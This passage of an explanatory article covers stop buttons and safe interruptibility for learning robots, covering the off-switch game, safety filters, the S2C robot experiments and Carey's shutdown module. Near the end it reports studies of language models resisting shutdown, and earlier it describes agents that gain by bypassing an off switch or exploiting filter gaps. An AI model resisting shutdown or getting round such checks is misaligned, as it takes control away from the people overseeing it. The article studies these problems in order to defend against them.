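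*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other common learning methods. Some methods train agents that completely ignore changes to their actions, while others train agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower the reward. Developers can therefore influence how a robot responds to its stop button just by choosing its learning method.

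### What the proof leaves out

The number θ is how often a press works, not how often people press the button. In the proof, θ can approach 1 only gradually, because the robot must keep getting chances to learn what happens past the point where people stop it. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that figure, but c can't be zero. Such failures might be tolerable for a button that redirects a robot, but they are unacceptable for an emergency stop.

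The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other and never stops trying every action. A robot that can break itself on the cellar stairs does not meet this condition, though it is the kind of robot that most needs a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can easily be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a better policy. Engineers often use these policy-search methods for walking robots.

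Indifference to stops also has drawbacks. In the example, the robot keeps choosing the hallway and earns 5 per trip on average instead of 7, while the residents keep having to stop it. If the real problem is the child in the hallway, the designer has to add that to the reward separately, for instance as a penalty for coming too close to people. Planned stops are also difficult, because a robot that acts as though nobody will interrupt it may start up the stairs with a box a minute before its nightly shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

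### A stop as information

A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from a stop, even when the person who pressed the button knew something it didn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the switch.

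Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that delivering a box now is worth 10 to the resident, and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because it would wake a baby.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the resident's decision | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting is best because the resident will press the switch only when the delivery would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot believes the action could do either good or harm.

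The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the resident makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by acting without asking when e exceeds one third. A robot that is certain the delivery is worth 10 has a reason to bypass the switch if the resident ever makes mistakes. Sometimes it should. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot can also be certain and wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates chooses badly, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

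Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) object in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original game gives the person all the relevant knowledge. In their main example, an assistant program has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

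| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about the other kind of code. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass even a person who never makes a mistake and wants exactly what it wants.

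In a home, the robot and the resident also know different things. The robot may sense that a box is about to split, while only the resident knows that the baby is asleep. If either could tell the other everything, the better-informed one could decide. But Garber and colleagues show that a partial remedy can backfire, since giving the person more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might fail to learn what people prefer.

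### Learning with the filter on

A safety filter can override the policy many times a second, so it could distort learning far more than a resident pressing a stop button. Many researchers concluded that a filter inevitably reduces performance, because a policy unaware of its filter may keep triggering overrides.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it doesn't have to. They treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. If φ(s, a) is the action that leaves the filter when the policy proposes a in state s, then the best value the robot can learn to reach satisfies

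max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The left side describes a robot that may propose any action but has a filter, and the right side describes a robot that knows which actions are safe and chooses only among those. The two sides are equal because a perfect filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone, so the filtered robot can take every safe action and no unsafe ones. A learning method that finds the best policy with the filter on has therefore found the best safe policy.

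The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The filter is perfect, which means that it blocks an action only if the action could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set.
- Every trial starts inside that set.
- The robot's surroundings, the reward and the filter do not change over time.
- The learning method would also converge on an ordinary problem of this kind without a filter.
- The same filter stays on when the robot goes into use.

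Engineers can rarely meet the first assumption for a walking robot, which has too many variables. A stricter filter would also block good actions, which could reduce the robot's reward. The third assumption fails if the furniture moves or the filter keeps learning. The theorem covers only the final result, so learning could still take longer with a filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated an escape manoeuvre before each action, and the car never hit anything while training with it. A filter that relied only on a learned estimate of danger allowed some collisions, but fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. Unlike a humanoid, the car could always reach a safe state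 by stopping.

Under the theorem, the robot learns from overrides as if they were facts about the world, which Orseau and Armstrong tried to prevent. The conflict is only apparent, because a filter that stays on permanently and blocks only dangerous actions is a fact about the robot's world. If it blocks the hallway half the time because a child is there, the long route really is better. A resident's stops are different because they depend on who is at home and paying attention.

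In the setting the proof covers, the policy has no reason to propose safe actions itself, because an unsafe proposal that the filter turns into the best safe action earns as much reward as proposing that action directly. This doesn't matter if the filter is perfect, but otherwise the policy may learn to exploit the filter's gaps, as the Road Runner program did with its Blocker. Engineers could add a small penalty for each override, but that would again give the robot a reason to avoid whatever triggers the filter.

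### A game of touchdown

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested learning through a filter in a game where an opponent could exploit any weakness. Two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other only has to hold it off until time runs out.

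The team's method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with this filter on, and keeps the same filter in use afterward. The team compared S2C with four methods that train one policy for both safety and winning. One ends the run at a violation, one subtracts a penalty from the reward, and two limit the expected violations in different ways. The team also tested these four policies with S2C's filter added after training, which made eight comparisons in all.

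In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the policy alone, and the figure after it is for the same policy with the filter added. A game counts as safe if the robot committed no violation.

| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, filter on throughout | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
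| Run ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Limit on violations (multiplier) | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but did little to improve their play. With equal roles, no win rate changed by more than 7.4 percentage points. In attack and defence, three of the four policies won less often, and the win rate fell by 22 points for the policy whose training runs had ended whenever a violation occurred. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not been trained with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter interrupted. S2C's policy had learned which moves the filter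 would allow. Its feints and abrupt turns also appeared earlier in training, perhaps because the filter steadied the robot while it tried them.

FAITH's driving test, which also compared training with and without the filter, had a similar result. Together, the two results are good evidence for training a robot with the filter it will later use. A company that buys a finished policy and adds its own filter may get a safer robot that does its job worse. S2C's robot still committed a violation in 10% to 12% of simulated games, so its filter was far from the perfect one in the theorem.

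The robot also played ten rounds of attack and ten of defence against a person. S2C scored in 7 rounds and held the person off in 7. The best rival scored in 5 and held the person off in 6, a gap that could easily be due to chance. S2C's robot committed a violation in 2 attacking rounds and 1 defending round. A policy trained with a limit on violations committed none as a defender, but it never held the person off because it just walked across the field. The team did not test filters added afterwards on the real robot, so the evidence comparing them with S2C comes entirely from simulation.

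### When a language model runs the robot

A language model can treat a stop as an obstacle without having learned from earlier stops, because its instructions already give it a task to finish. In Palisade Research's 2026 demonstration, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) offers an explanation based on a related software-only test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and found out partway through that its next step would shut it down before it could hand in the answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

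| What the instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |

The model complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't necessarily resist in the other 93%, because the researchers counted anything except compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. With the clearest instructions, two OpenAI models complied every time, and all three did when told they would be wiped and replaced. All three also complied every time if the shutdown came after the task. The researchers conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that the test is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

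This reading of the test is plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened on the robot. Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behavior rarer in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. A reader who replied to Google DeepMind's post argued that clear instructions may merely outweigh the model's reasoning that a shutdown interferes with its task, and that this reasoning may grow stronger as models improve. Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

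For someone standing next to the robot, whether it stops matters more than its motive. An owner who tells the robot to bring in all the shopping before the rain starts creates the same conflict as the maths test, and probably won't think to add that the stop button takes priority.

### Keeping the stop out of the policy's reach

The stop should therefore not depend on software that the policy or the language model can change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) reaches this conclusion from a weakness in the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot represents its own uncertainty correctly. In its example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the robot can ever gain, so the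 person would be better off without it. If a separate mechanism forces the robot to obey the order, the person can gain an average of 0.9 from the same faulty robot.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module, ideally one that engineers can verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The box arm's gate switch already fits this description. On the home robot, the controller that keeps it balanced during a stop can run on a separate computer. That computer receives the stop signal directly, and neither the policy nor a language model can write to it.

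Such a module can't keep the robot from avoiding the places where people use it. In another version of Carey's example, the faulty robot can take a path on which the order never reaches it, which brings back the average loss of 2.5. The home robot does the same when it takes its long route around the house, even though its program has no fault. A wireless stop button that works in every room and in the garden would help, provided somebody is watching the robot there.
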